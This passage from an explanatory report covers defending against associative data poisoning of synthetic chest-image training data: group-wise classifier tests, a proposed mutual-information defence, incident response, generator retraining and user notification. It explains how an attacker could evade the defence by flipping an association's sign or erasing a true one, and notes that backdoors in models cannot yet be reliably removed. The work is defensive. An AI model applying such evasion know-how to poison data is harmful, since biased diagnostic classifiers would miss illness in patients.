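For the chest images, the most direct test is to run the classifier on images from real patients and count missed illnesses and false diagnoses separately for women and men. Overall accuracy is not enough, because in the example of the rarer disease it fell by only 1.5 percentage points even though the classifier never diagnosed the disease in a man.

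The test needs enough ill patients in each group. With 500 patients and an illness rate of 10%, it would include about 25 ill men and 25 ill women. That is enough to notice that the classifier finds 75% of the ill women and none of the ill men. But a gap of 10 points could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about 24 points.

The real patients in the test set must not come from the poisoned corpus, where a classifier that follows the false association would still score well. The team should also test a classifier trained on real data or without the suspect source, because unpoisoned synthetic data can create gaps too.

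### The two-stage defence

Mohus and colleagues propose a defence that uses the pair tests to repair the data, but they have not tested it. The defender first calculates the mutual information (MI) of every labelled pair and flags those with extreme values. The defender then makes each flagged pair independent by resampling the data, changing labels or running associative poisoning in reverse.

The first stage can miss an attack because MI doesn't show an association's direction. In CelebA, the MCC between being male and having high cheekbones is about −0.25. An attacker who replaced roughly 28,700 training images could change it to +0.25, and the MI would stay at about 0.029 nats. A defender who used the MCC instead and knew its original value would at least see the sign change. An attacker could also remove a true association entirely, which would make the pair look harmless.

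The second stage can do more harm than the attack, because the strongest associations in a useful dataset often include those the classifier needs. A shadow on the lung that matches the diagnosis 80% of the time has an MCC of 0.6 with it, three times that of the engineer's planted association. A defender who automatically made the most strongly associated pairs independent would remove this sign of the disease before reaching the planted association.

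Less central associations can also be true. Suppose a disease affects 14% of men and 6% of women. Forcing disease and sex to be independent in the data would make the rate 10% for both, and a classifier trained on that data would underestimate men's risk.

The repair also uses up data. When both features are evenly split, the share of images the team must discard equals the MCC, so removing an association of 0.2 means discarding 20% of the corpus. If each repair removed a fifth of the remaining images, five repairs would leave about a third of the corpus. Changing labels keeps every image, but it would add false diagnoses to the data if the association was natural. Reverse poisoning needs suitable replacement images.

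Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that the defence needs labels, can shrink a dataset considerably and may treat natural associations as planted ones. They suggest adding a trusted reference set or an expert review, and both seem essential. The team could then restore a pair's association to its level in the reference set instead of forcing it to zero, and keep any association an expert can explain. Repairing one pair still doesn't make the rest of a suspect source trustworthy.

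### When a test fails

The team should stop using the corpus and the generator, and save copies of both along with the access logs. It can then calculate the association separately for each source. Suppose sex and diagnosis have an MCC of 0.2 in the whole chest-image corpus. If the MCC is 0.5 in the open dataset and zero elsewhere, the open dataset is the likely cause. If only the web and hospital images show the association, the annotators are the more likely cause, because they diagnosed only those 6,000 images. If the original files from every source look normal, someone probably changed the assembled corpus in the shared folder.

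The team then rebuilds the corpus from the original files without the suspect source. Leaving out the open dataset would reduce the chest-image corpus to 6,000 images and change its other proportions, so the team would have to repeat the tests. If the annotators are at fault, the team can keep the images and have radiologists diagnose them again.

The team should then train a new generator, preferably from scratch. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty while keeping a model's normal performance. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes discarding a flagged model as the main option. For a large model, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the suspect data entered training would take less compute. The team should test the new generator the same way as the old one, because the difference in results shows how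 much the suspect source contributed.

People who use the synthetic data need prompt notice of the problem. The notice should identify the affected versions by their hashes, name the features involved, and give the size and direction of the shift (for example, 60% of the women in the synthetic images are labelled ill, compared with 40% of the men). It should also include a request that users stop training on the data, test existing classifiers by group, and pass the notice on to anyone who received a copy of the data.

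The team doesn't need to prove an attack before sending the notice. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, and a false association harms patients whether or not somebody planted it. If a hospital already uses an affected classifier, it also needs to know which patients to recheck. In the rarer-disease example, these would be the men with the sign of illness whom the classifier had labelled healthy.
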